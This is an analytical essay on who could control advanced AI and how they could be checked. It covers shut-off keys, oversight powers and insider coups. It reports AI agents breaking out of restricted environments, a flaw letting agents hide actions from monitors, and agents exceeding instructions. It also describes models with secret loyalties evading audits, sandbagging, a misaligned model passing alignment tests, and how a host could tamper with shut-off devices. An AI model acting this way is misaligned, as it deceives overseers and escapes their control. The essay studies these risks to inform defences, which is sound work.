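The clearest sign that one company could build the most capable AI and keep control of it would be a growing lead over its nearest competitor, measured in months and including unreleased models. No company has led Epoch's index for a full year since GPT-4 lost the top place in February 2024. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. If other companies did the same, evaluators could compare their best internal models and warn governments if one company was far ahead.

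Companies could also measure how much each new model speeds up research by randomly giving some teams the new model and others the previous one, then comparing their progress. This would be much better evidence than asking employees how productive they feel. If a one-point rise in ECI regularly made research more than 15% more productive, the acceleration might be close to sustaining itself.

To interpret the results, outsiders would need to know how many researchers and chips each company uses. If a company's algorithms improved faster and faster while its staff and computing power stayed the same, AI would be the most likely cause. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, and only uncertain estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024.

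Anthropic plans to publish its automation index regularly, but one company's figures cannot show whether it is getting further ahead of its competitors. Those competitors would also have to publish figures based on the same method, and outsiders would have to check them. Governments would have good reason to inspect a company that stopped publishing such figures, or that stopped selling its best models while continuing to buy chips.

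## Who could overrule or remove the holder

If evaluators found that one company was far ahead, they could warn a government, but the warning would help only if someone could still stop the company. To check a holder that acts openly, outsiders need the power to find out what it is doing, veto its decisions and dismiss the people in charge. On paper, these powers would be divided as follows.

| Holder | Who can demand information | Who can veto | Who can dismiss |
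|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Courts, regulators, Congress | Host government | The board, and whoever elects it |
| National project | Congress, government auditors | Congress, by law or by refusing money; courts | The president, for officials; voters or Congress, for the president |
| Coalition of democracies | Governments on its board | The United States alone; several allies together on major decisions | Members can replace the contractor, but nobody can expel the United States |
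| Global consortium | Member states | Great powers, if they keep a veto | Member states, though MAGIC has no procedure for it |
| AI ruler | Nobody, unless the AI cooperates | Nobody, unless its builders leave a working switch | Nobody, unless its mandate expires |

Some of these powers are narrower than they look. According to Forethought, only countries with more than 1% of the investment in MacAskill's coalition would sit on its board of governors. A poor country that received some free equity but bought none would probably have no seat.

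Foreign governments would also have some power over an American company. Bostrom notes that they could refuse to let it do business within their borders or, as a last resort, seize its data centres there. If the company were a public benefit corporation, they could buy shares and sue it in American courts for neglecting its public mission. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company bring such a suit, so almost any government could afford one. But directors have wide discretion in balancing profit against the mission, and an intelligence explosion might be over before the court ruled.

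### Two boards that reversed themselves

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the power to do this. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and put its mission before investors' profits, and four of the six directors supported the decision. Altman had no special shares that would let him outvote them. Yet he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

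The staff defeated the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended that deal. The directors could have insisted on their legal authority, but they might have been left with hardly any researchers. They had also explained so little about the dismissal that employees had no strong reason to support it.

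In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can block a model's release. The formal power to dismiss the chief executive therefore survived, but the foundation was a weak check on the corporation because nearly the same people sat on both boards at first. Staff could also still threaten to leave, as they had before.

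Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had a similar crisis in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the board had reportedly been preparing to remove him. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it had reinstated him by 23 November, after Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

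At both companies the directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but other people could make their choice too damaging to carry through. The Nvidia case also weakens the argument that a government will restrain a company, because the president helped keep Nvidia's chief executive in office.

### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

Congress can ban a government project or refuse to fund it, but only if it knows the project exists. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom points out that even they received very little information. The War Department hid the spending, which eventually reached about $2 billion, inside larger military budgets. In 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few leaders of Congress about the bomb so that they would keep funding it.

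As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in military spending. In 1943 it began to ask about a huge, unexplained plant in Washington State. Truman had the power to find out more, but he agreed to drop the inquiry when Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him by telephone that the plant was part of a secret project. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but received no proper briefing on the atomic bomb until after Franklin Roosevelt died in April and he became president.

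The size of its data centres would make a national AGI project harder to hide, and Congress has had permanent intelligence committees since the 1970s. But those committees learn about secret programmes mainly from the agencies that run them, and an official could again ask legislators not to interfere, this time citing a race with China.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends specialised auditors beyond the government's usual ones, and a team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of development. Another office would plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures would produce the facts that Congress needs, but the auditors would need a legal right to report to it directly. If they reported only to the project's director, he could withhold their findings.

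Even a well-informed Congress can be slow. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, to testify. The administration fought the subpoena in court, and he did not testify until June 2021. Removing a president takes a majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate, and the Senate has never convicted one.

### Promises and duties in 2026

#### Pledges and pauses

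The companies' own safety promises were the main limits on frontier AI development in the United States in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had a reason, since pausing alone might only help a less careful rival. But nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, because Anthropic had made it voluntarily.

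Companies did pause some training later in the year, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI next paused training on 20 September for 11 days, after one of its models had reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it made the necessary fixes before resuming training.

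OpenAI alone decided when the pause should end. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The evaluators could inspect the company and publish their findings, but could not order it to keep a model switched off.

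These pauses are evidence that companies will give up some progress for safety, but they gave up little. The best score on Epoch's index rises by about 15 points a year, so a company that lost 11 days of progress would fall behind by about half a point. The delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November would set it back about 1.7 points. Neither is much evidence of whether a company would stop for a year, or stop when it was about to gain control of advanced AI.

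#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. In one page, they agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes:

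- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor

The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, though Trump has called it "morally binding". The companies later agreed to some deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They said they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

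The external auditor is the most useful part because someone outside the company would see the evidence. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. The energy company Enron also chose and paid its own auditor before it collapsed in 2001. The board committee is only as independent as the people who elect the board. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Musk could replace directors who opposed him.

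Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to deliver its recommendations, until around 1 February 2027. El Cronista noted in early October that nothing the administration had released gave the force a role in enforcing the White House accord.

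Clayton said that month that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was responding partly to Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. The task force was considering whether to make companies report such incidents. Mandatory reports would give the government information that it now depends on companies to volunteer, but would not give it any new power to stop those companies.

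The public can't easily check the government's work either. Under Trump's June order, officials completed a framework for voluntary reviews of new models by 1 August. The White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework*. In September a group of organisations was still asking for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that Congress needed to see it to write good laws. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying the same standard to every company.

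#### What the law requires

Binding duties came mostly from the states. Several require AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. California has passed laws setting up a process for validating AI auditors. According to Crowell & Moring, recent AI break-ins helped prompt these state laws. Companies cannot withdraw from them as signatories can from the accord. But an audit law that lets outsiders examine a company does not necessarily give them the power to stop it.

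The federal government may also override the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

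Technology companies want one national standard because state rules can conflict. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects to a proposal that would block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection is strong if Congress passes weak rules or none, since nobody else could fill the gap. It would matter less if Congress adopted the strictest state rules for the whole country.

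Proposals for stronger federal powers include mandatory safety frameworks and kill switches, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The new majorities can issue subpoenas without his signature, so 2027 is more likely to bring more information about AI companies than new powers to stop them.

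### How shut-off keys would work

Laws and votes are useless against a holder that ignores them. Shut-off keys are meant to let outsiders stop the machines directly. With nine countries holding keys and four messages needed each day, the switch that Bostrom suggests would work like this:

1. Each country writes a message with the day's date and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Nobody can forge the signature without that key.
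2. A sealed device in the data centre checks the signatures and dates, so that nobody can reuse an old message.
3. If at least four valid messages arrive, the chips run for another day. If three or fewer arrive, they stop.

Any six countries can therefore halt the data centre, but no fewer. In general, if M countries hold keys and the data centre needs N messages, halting it takes M − N + 1 countries. The host could not keep the chips running by cutting the cables, because the device stops them when it receives no messages.

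The number of messages the data centre needs to keep running, N, strongly affects how easily other countries can halt it. Suppose N is four and the United States, as host, holds one of the nine keys. It will always send its own message, so halting the centre requires six of the other eight countries to withhold theirs. If each of the eight independently has a 70% chance of being willing to do so in a real emergency, the chance of a halt is only about 55%. If N were seven, three countries would be enough, and the chance would rise to about 99%.

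But a system that is easier to stop is also easier to misuse. If each of the eight countries had a 10% chance of withholding its message for selfish reasons in some dispute, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 4% if three could stop the system, and almost zero if it took six. Real governments wouldn't decide independently, since the United States could threaten all of them at once.

#### Why the host might defeat them

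The main weakness is that the machines are on the host's territory. The host's engineers could open the sealed device and replace the list of keys it accepts, or bypass it and connect the chips to their own controller. They could also copy the model weights to a data centre without such a device. If the device checked for messages only once a week, the host might have several days to do any of this before the chips stopped.

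Builders could make tampering harder by putting the check inside each chip and designing the chip to destroy itself if anyone opened it. A state with its own chip designers and enough time might still succeed. The keys would probably be better at alerting other countries than at stopping the host, because the host would have to break its agreement visibly and might need weeks to get everything running again. Other countries could use that time to cut off supplies or threaten force, if they were still strong enough for this to matter.

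MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shut-off keys. In a footnote, Forethought suggests a milder version, in which each founding member owns a share of the chips and can destroy its share if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. A country can destroy chips on its own soil without cryptography, and the United States could not easily prevent it.

The threat would still be limited. If the allies owned half of the chips and destroyed them, the United States would keep the other half. At the current growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, it could replace the loss in about seven months, or longer if the allies also stopped supplying chipmaking equipment. If the United States already had a superintelligence, half of the chips might be enough.

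### When rulers no longer need people

Most checks on rulers ultimately work because rulers need other people's labour. A court has no army, so it relies on officials to carry out its rulings. A parliament's power to refuse taxes matters because a government has to pay its soldiers and clerks.

In March 1920, troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, seized Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants refused to work for him, and the central bank would not give him money. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off electricity and water. Kapp had the soldiers and the government buildings, but he gave up after four days because he could not run the country.

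OpenAI's employees used the same kind of power in 2023, though to restore a chief executive rather than remove one. Their threat to quit worked because the company could not build AI without them. If AI had done nearly all the research, the directors could have let the staff leave. But a chief executive who controlled that AI could have ignored the staff and the directors. A government with AI soldiers and officials could survive a strike like the one that defeated Kapp.

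Rulers would probably lose their need for human workers gradually. People at the AI companies still supervise the work that AI does, and they could refuse to continue. Soldiers, police and power-station workers may be harder to replace, because replacing them also requires robots. A holder could therefore stop needing its researchers years before it stopped needing everyone else, and in those years a wider strike or the army's refusal to obey might still defeat it.

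A law could preserve some of this dependence, for example by requiring people employed outside the project to approve each large training run, or by forbidding the army to replace more than a certain share of its soldiers with machines. Such rules would give outsiders a chance to refuse before the holder could do without them, but a holder that no longer needed people could ignore the rules. Dependence on foreign chips and equipment would be harder to escape, because the holder would first have to build factories to make its own.

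## How insiders could take the controls

A country that wants to restrain a holder of advanced AI, for instance by withholding chips, has to know who is giving the orders. If a few insiders had taken over, other countries might spend months bargaining with people who no longer controlled the AI.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways insiders could take control in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025): AI workers that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. They focus mainly on someone seizing a country, but the same mechanisms could let someone capture a company or an international project. All three require AI much more capable than anything available in 2025.

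### The three mechanisms

#### AI workers loyal to one leader

An institution that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whom the AI obeys, and the decision can favour the person at the top even if nobody is planning a coup. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would slow the work. The system will then carry out legal but dangerous orders, perhaps including one to give the next model a hidden loyalty.

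An army could rush robot soldiers into service during a crisis. The robots might be required to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone having specified which comes first when the two conflict. They might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might refuse.

AI companies already rely heavily on AI workers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work. People still set the overall direction and decide which models to train and release. Nothing suggests that these agents are loyal to one executive.

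#### Secret loyalties that pass to later models

An AI secretly loyal to one person could get into institutions that would reject it if the loyalty were known. A chief executive might order the company's internal AI to make its successor secretly loyal to him. That model could do the same to its own successor, and so on, until a loyal model reached the government or the army. The army might test the model carefully before buying it, but by then the loyalty could be several generations old, and the company's own AI might be helping the new model pass the tests.

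Few people may be able to notice an insider taking control of a company's AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from such figures that people review at most about 0.0001% of the agents' activity. They also worry that, even without a human plotter, a misaligned AI that does AI research could make its successors misaligned too.

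The closest public case so far to a model with a built-in loyalty to one person came in July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. Users could see this because Grok displayed its searches, but someone who deliberately gave a model such a loyalty would presumably try to hide it.

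#### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

One person with sole use of the strongest AI would have a large advantage even if the army and government still employed people. He could ask it for a political strategy or for help breaking into military computers. Forethought also fears that an executive with a large robot workforce could build weapons in secret. The executive might not need many weapons, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

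Access to the most dangerous models could narrow for ordinary reasons. A company might keep them from most of its employees, while the chief executive claims an exemption because he needs them for his work. A president could claim one too, citing national security. Once AI does the research, human researchers also no longer need the newest models for their jobs.

### How each mechanism helps the others

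AI workers openly loyal to one insider could make the next model secretly loyal to that insider without any other person knowing. Exclusive access to stronger AI would help keep the loyalty secret, because outside auditors would have only weaker AI to help them look for it. The secretly loyal model could in turn make the insider's access more exclusive by doing its best work for the insider and giving everyone else slightly worse or misleading advice.

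Forethought illustrates this with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As superintelligence approaches, he fears that the Pentagon will misuse it, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems loyal to him personally. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect these loyalties, and the army buys drones and tanks that the project's AI designed. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

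Reeves initially wants faster research, and later he wants to keep a dangerous technology from people he distrusts. Because he doesn't plan to seize power from the start, the story is more believable than one about a would-be dictator who deceives everyone for years. But it also requires a lot to go wrong: nobody stops him from removing the researchers, no competitor can check his models, and the army relies on one project for nearly all its AI.

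### The likeliest insider in each candidate

| Holder | Likeliest insider | Main opportunity | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Chief executive | Can demand unrestricted use of internal models | Employees, outside evaluators |
| National project | Head of state, or the project's director | Has a lawful claim to obedience | Contractor's staff, officers, Congress |
| Coalition of democracies | Head of the dominant member's government | Has most of the votes and many of the machines | Allied experts |
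| Global consortium | Director and permanent staff | Know far more than the delegates who oversee them | Experts from rival member states |
| AI ruler | The people who write its goals | Can favour themselves before it takes power | Almost nobody once it rules |

Formal powers are only part of the danger in a company. Even a chief executive with few votes could probably get access to models that most employees aren't allowed to use. Senior engineers could tamper with a model for their own ends or for someone paying or threatening them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists insiders among four groups that might do this, along with foreign states, terrorists and misaligned AI agents.

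A head of state has an advantage over the head of a company, because people expect the army and civil service to obey him. A president who wants military AI to put his orders first can present this as ordinary civilian control. An article in Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company could, without being asked, build in whatever bias it thinks the executive wants, hoping to have its models approved sooner. Congress and the courts would then have no written order to find.

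In MacAskill's coalition too, the American president would be the insider most likely to take control, since his government would make the day-to-day decisions. MacAskill's plan to split the model weights among the founders would protect the allies against a president who tries to take the weights, but not against a model already loyal to him, because six governments would believe that model was safe and unlock it themselves.

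No single government would be in charge of a global consortium, so the permanent staff would matter more. Delegates come and go, few of them could judge a training run, and the director could decide what they hear. On the other hand, Chinese and American experts would each have a strong reason to check the AI for loyalty to the other side, though less reason to suspect loyalty to the director, who might belong to neither.

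Insiders who write an AI ruler's goals would have to act before it took power, and they could do so without writing anything suspicious. Any set of goals leaves some cases unclear. If the AI settled these by asking what the writers had meant, they could have secretly intended something that no other reader would find in the text. Forethought considers letting a committee interpret the document, but if the AI always deferred to the committee, the committee could take over. An AI that relied on its own reading might act on a loophole nobody had foreseen. Forethought's best suggestion is to test the AI beforehand on an enormous number of strange cases, which would catch many accidents but might miss a bias that the writers had limited to one situation.

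#### The contractor's engineers

A company's engineers would still be insiders if governments were in charge. In Aschenbrenner's joint venture, the Harrises' national project and MacAskill's coalition, companies would still develop the AI. Officials could choose the contractor and approve the model specification, but the engineers would prepare the training data, run the training and know most about the result. The appeals court relied on much the same point when it ruled against Anthropic.

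Replacing the contractor might not help. A new company would probably start from the old one's model and data to avoid losing years of work, and could inherit a secret loyalty with them. A government could employ the engineers directly, but they would keep the same access. A consortium that built its own AI would also have to recruit many of its researchers from existing companies.

Government-led projects have at least two groups of powerful insiders, officials and engineers. This could make them safer than a company if each group watched the other. For example, engineers might expose a president who demanded personal loyalty from the AI, and officials might catch an engineer who tampered with it. But each group must know enough to notice the other's misconduct, and officials would usually know much less about the model than the people who trained it.

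### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

In 2024, experiments with "sleeper agent" models showed that hidden behaviour could survive ordinary safety training. Researchers have since put more effort into testing whether auditors can detect such behaviour without being told what to look for.

Auditors did best in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on five models, three that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that were harmless. A researcher working with an AI auditor correctly sorted all five within two hours. The AI auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations but left it out of its overall report, which drew on about 2,100 conversations. The test was easy because the saboteurs made no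 special effort to hide.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually deny. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was correct. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22%.

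These rates are not reassuring, given that the auditor had a generous ten guesses. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger auditor might do better, but the model being audited might also be better at hiding if it were stronger.

Access to a model's weights or training data seems to matter a great deal for discovering its hidden objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one that could not examine the model's weights or training data.

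The experiment closest to a political takeover used small open models loyal to one politician. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that the three main models acted on this loyalty in about 70% of the situations meant to trigger it, and almost never elsewhere. They then tried five kinds of black-box test, in which auditors see only what a model writes, and collected 30 answers for each. When the auditors didn't know which politician the model served, none of the answers revealed the loyalty, even if the auditors were told when it became active. When they knew the politician, 0% to 17% of answers revealed it, depending on the model and the test.

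The 17% means that five out of 30 answers revealed the loyalty, which would have given an auditor who read all 30 good reason to investigate. Three other versions of the model were much harder to catch, with at most one revealing answer in 30.

Auditors of an AI company could often guess whom a secretly loyal model might serve. They could test for loyalty to a short list of people: the chief executive, his closest colleagues and the president. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, similarly argues that because a secret loyalty serves a particular person, it gives defenders a starting point that they lack when a model is misaligned in some unknown way.

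Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. An AI monitor that read samples could pick out suspicious examples even when they were rare, although it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. This method requires the company to hand over the real data, but an insider could give auditors a cleaned copy.

A loyal model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten models and one audit team, too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. It concludes that people are still better than AI auditors at detecting sandbagging. That is a problem if models become too numerous and fast for people to examine.

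Auditing may be getting harder. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from Hacker-Opus, a model Anthropic had trained to be misaligned. Hacker-Opus pursued high scores and served no particular person, so it is only indirect evidence about secret loyalties. But if tests miss a model that will attack other computers to get a better score, they could also miss a carefully limited loyalty.

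### Which defences an insider could switch off

A defence is most useful against a chief executive if removing it requires someone else's agreement, but a chief executive could remove many of the simplest defences alone.

#### Rules against helping with a takeover

Anthropic's constitution already requires Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. An insider who wanted that help would need a version of the model without this rule. But companies often keep versions with few restrictions for research, and the people in charge can rewrite the model's specification. Researchers who study hidden loyalties also have a legitimate reason to create models that have them, so a complete ban on creating such models would stop work that auditors depend on.

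Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve sensitive requests and recording those requests for later review. This is better than trusting one executive, but AI advice could weaken it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent secretly promoted one option chose it 86% of the time. Requiring several approvals would add little protection if all the approvers consulted the same disloyal AI.

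Rules in a contract between a company and a government last longer, since neither side can change them alone. They offer little protection if the president and the chief executive are working together.

#### Independent audits

An insider can choose a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor sees or end the contract. A law that names the auditor and guarantees access to the weights, training data and code would remove those options. Auditors would also need AI nearly as capable as the company's own, or they might miss what its best model had hidden.

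Companies can protect some evidence in advance by calculating a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and depositing it with several outside organisations. If anyone altered the model later, its fingerprint would no longer match the deposited one. But this would not reveal a loyalty already present when training ended. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main technical defences "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that companies will pay for enough of this work without government help.

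#### Several suppliers

A chief executive cannot cancel his competitors' contracts. If an army bought equal numbers of robots from three companies and one company's robots turned against it, it would still have the other two-thirds. However, the companies would have to be independent at every stage of development. If all three designed their robots with the same project's AI, that AI could give every robot in the army the same secret loyalty.

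This defence works better against company insiders than against heads of state, because a president could cancel the contracts or merge the AI projects. It would disappear under any plan that left only one frontier project.

#### Shared access

A company could give employees, auditors and legislators from every party the same models that its chief executive uses. He could still cut off their access, but they would almost certainly notice, and some would have the power to respond. Wider access could also lead more people to misuse dangerous abilities. Forethought would therefore share advice on strategy widely, give hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and keep weapons research under several government bodies.

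Several suppliers and shared access are harder for a chief executive to remove than rules that only the company can enforce, because other people have their own reasons to keep them. Forethought argues that even removable defences are worth having, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Reeves fits this description, and a rule that kept a few human researchers on each team might have been enough to stop him. Such a rule would not stop someone who was determined to take over and had the authority to change it.

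### Reasons to doubt that insiders would succeed

Sceptics have a good argument from history. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, even though more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Forethought accepts that even attempts are rare in mature democracies, and attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too.

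A recent example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside, some by climbing over the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag them out, and Yoon gave in after about six hours. A rich democracy survived partly because people disobeyed. Robots that put the president's orders first might have cleared the building before the vote.

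Conspiracies also tend to leak. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it in any given year. The chance of exposure that year is about 87% if 100 people know, but only about 6% if three do. At today's AI companies, many people would probably have to know, and employees already talk to journalists about internal disagreements. Replacing employees with AI systems would make smaller plots possible. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would restore some of the risk of exposure, but a leader who controlled the systems' training could leave out this behavior.

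As long as several companies have similar models, a chief executive who moved openly against the government would face the police, the army and his competitors' AI. This makes an early coup by a company very unlikely. Such opposition offers less protection against models that are secretly loyal to an insider, because he could keep the plot hidden until his competitors had fallen behind or his models were running the army's equipment.

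Current AI would also be an unreliable accomplice. Agents that exceed their instructions, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might expose a plot or wreck it. Better alignment would remove this obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't intelligent enough, or aware enough of their situation, to scheme persistently for someone. An insider might also be wrong to think his AI was loyal, and it could take power from him afterwards.

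These arguments make a sudden armed takeover in the next few years improbable, but they are weaker against an insider who doesn't need soldiers. A survey cited by Banerjee and Aarne found that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, so a secretly loyal model could influence government by slanting its advice. Coups are rare in rich countries, but chief executives quite often win disputes with their boards, as Sam Altman did in 2023. If a company controlled advanced AI, its chief executive could take control of it in the same way, without breaking any law.

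## Whose consent the holder would have

A chief executive who legally took control of advanced AI would still have no obvious right to govern everyone else. A holder could claim that right on the grounds that it represents the people it governs, that it gained control through a fair procedure, or that it rules so well that it needs nobody's consent.

A company justifies its control mainly by results. Anthropic's founders, for example, present themselves as unusually good stewards of the company's mission. A company can also point to a lawful procedure, since its investors bought their shares under existing property law, but buying them doesn't give anyone the right to govern people who own no shares.

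A national project in a democracy could claim to represent its own citizens, who elected the government. It could offer foreigners only a promise of good results, such as that American control would be better for them than Chinese control. A coalition of democracies would represent more people, but everyone outside it would be in the same position as those foreigners. A global consortium could claim that it represents nearly everyone and that every member agreed to its treaty, although some of its governments have never won a free election.

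An AI ruler would depend almost entirely on results for its legitimacy. Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate people's wishes would give it some claim to represent them, but predicting what people would want is different from asking them.

### Bostrom's inequality calculation

Bostrom argues that a company with shareholders around the world could represent humanity better than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use to measure inequality of income or wealth. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and almost 1 if one person has everything.

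To calculate the Gini coefficient for political influence, we rank everyone in the world from least to most influential and plot the share of all influence held by the bottom 10%, the bottom 20%, and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is G = 1 − 2B.

If a share p of humanity holds all the influence equally, the curve stays at zero until it reaches the people in control, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base p and height 1, so B = p/2 and G = 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so an American project scores about 0.96. Bostrom admits that this assumes every American would have equal influence, which is optimistic.

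For the company, he starts with global wealth, which has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89. Share ownership is probably more unequal, because in the United States the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of total wealth. He therefore estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, though he has no direct measurement.

Bostrom does not apply the formula to a coalition, but it can be applied to MacAskill's plan, whose nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9.3% of humanity. If all of these people had equal influence, the coalition would score about 0.91, the same as Bostrom's company. But their influence would be unequal, because the United States would have most of the votes. If only the founders could vote, the score would be about 0.94.

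Bostrom's company also looks worse if some shares carry extra votes, as he allows. Suppose a few founders hold half the votes, and the other half is spread as unequally as share ownership. Everyone else then has half as much influence as before, which halves the area under the curve and raises the score to between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for an American project.

| Who has the votes | Gini coefficient |
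|---|---|
| One person | Almost 1 |
| All Americans equally | 0.96 |
| Shareholders worldwide, with half the votes held by a few founders | 0.95–0.96 |
| The nine founding countries, with MacAskill's voting shares | 0.94 |
| Everyone in the nine founding countries equally | 0.91 |
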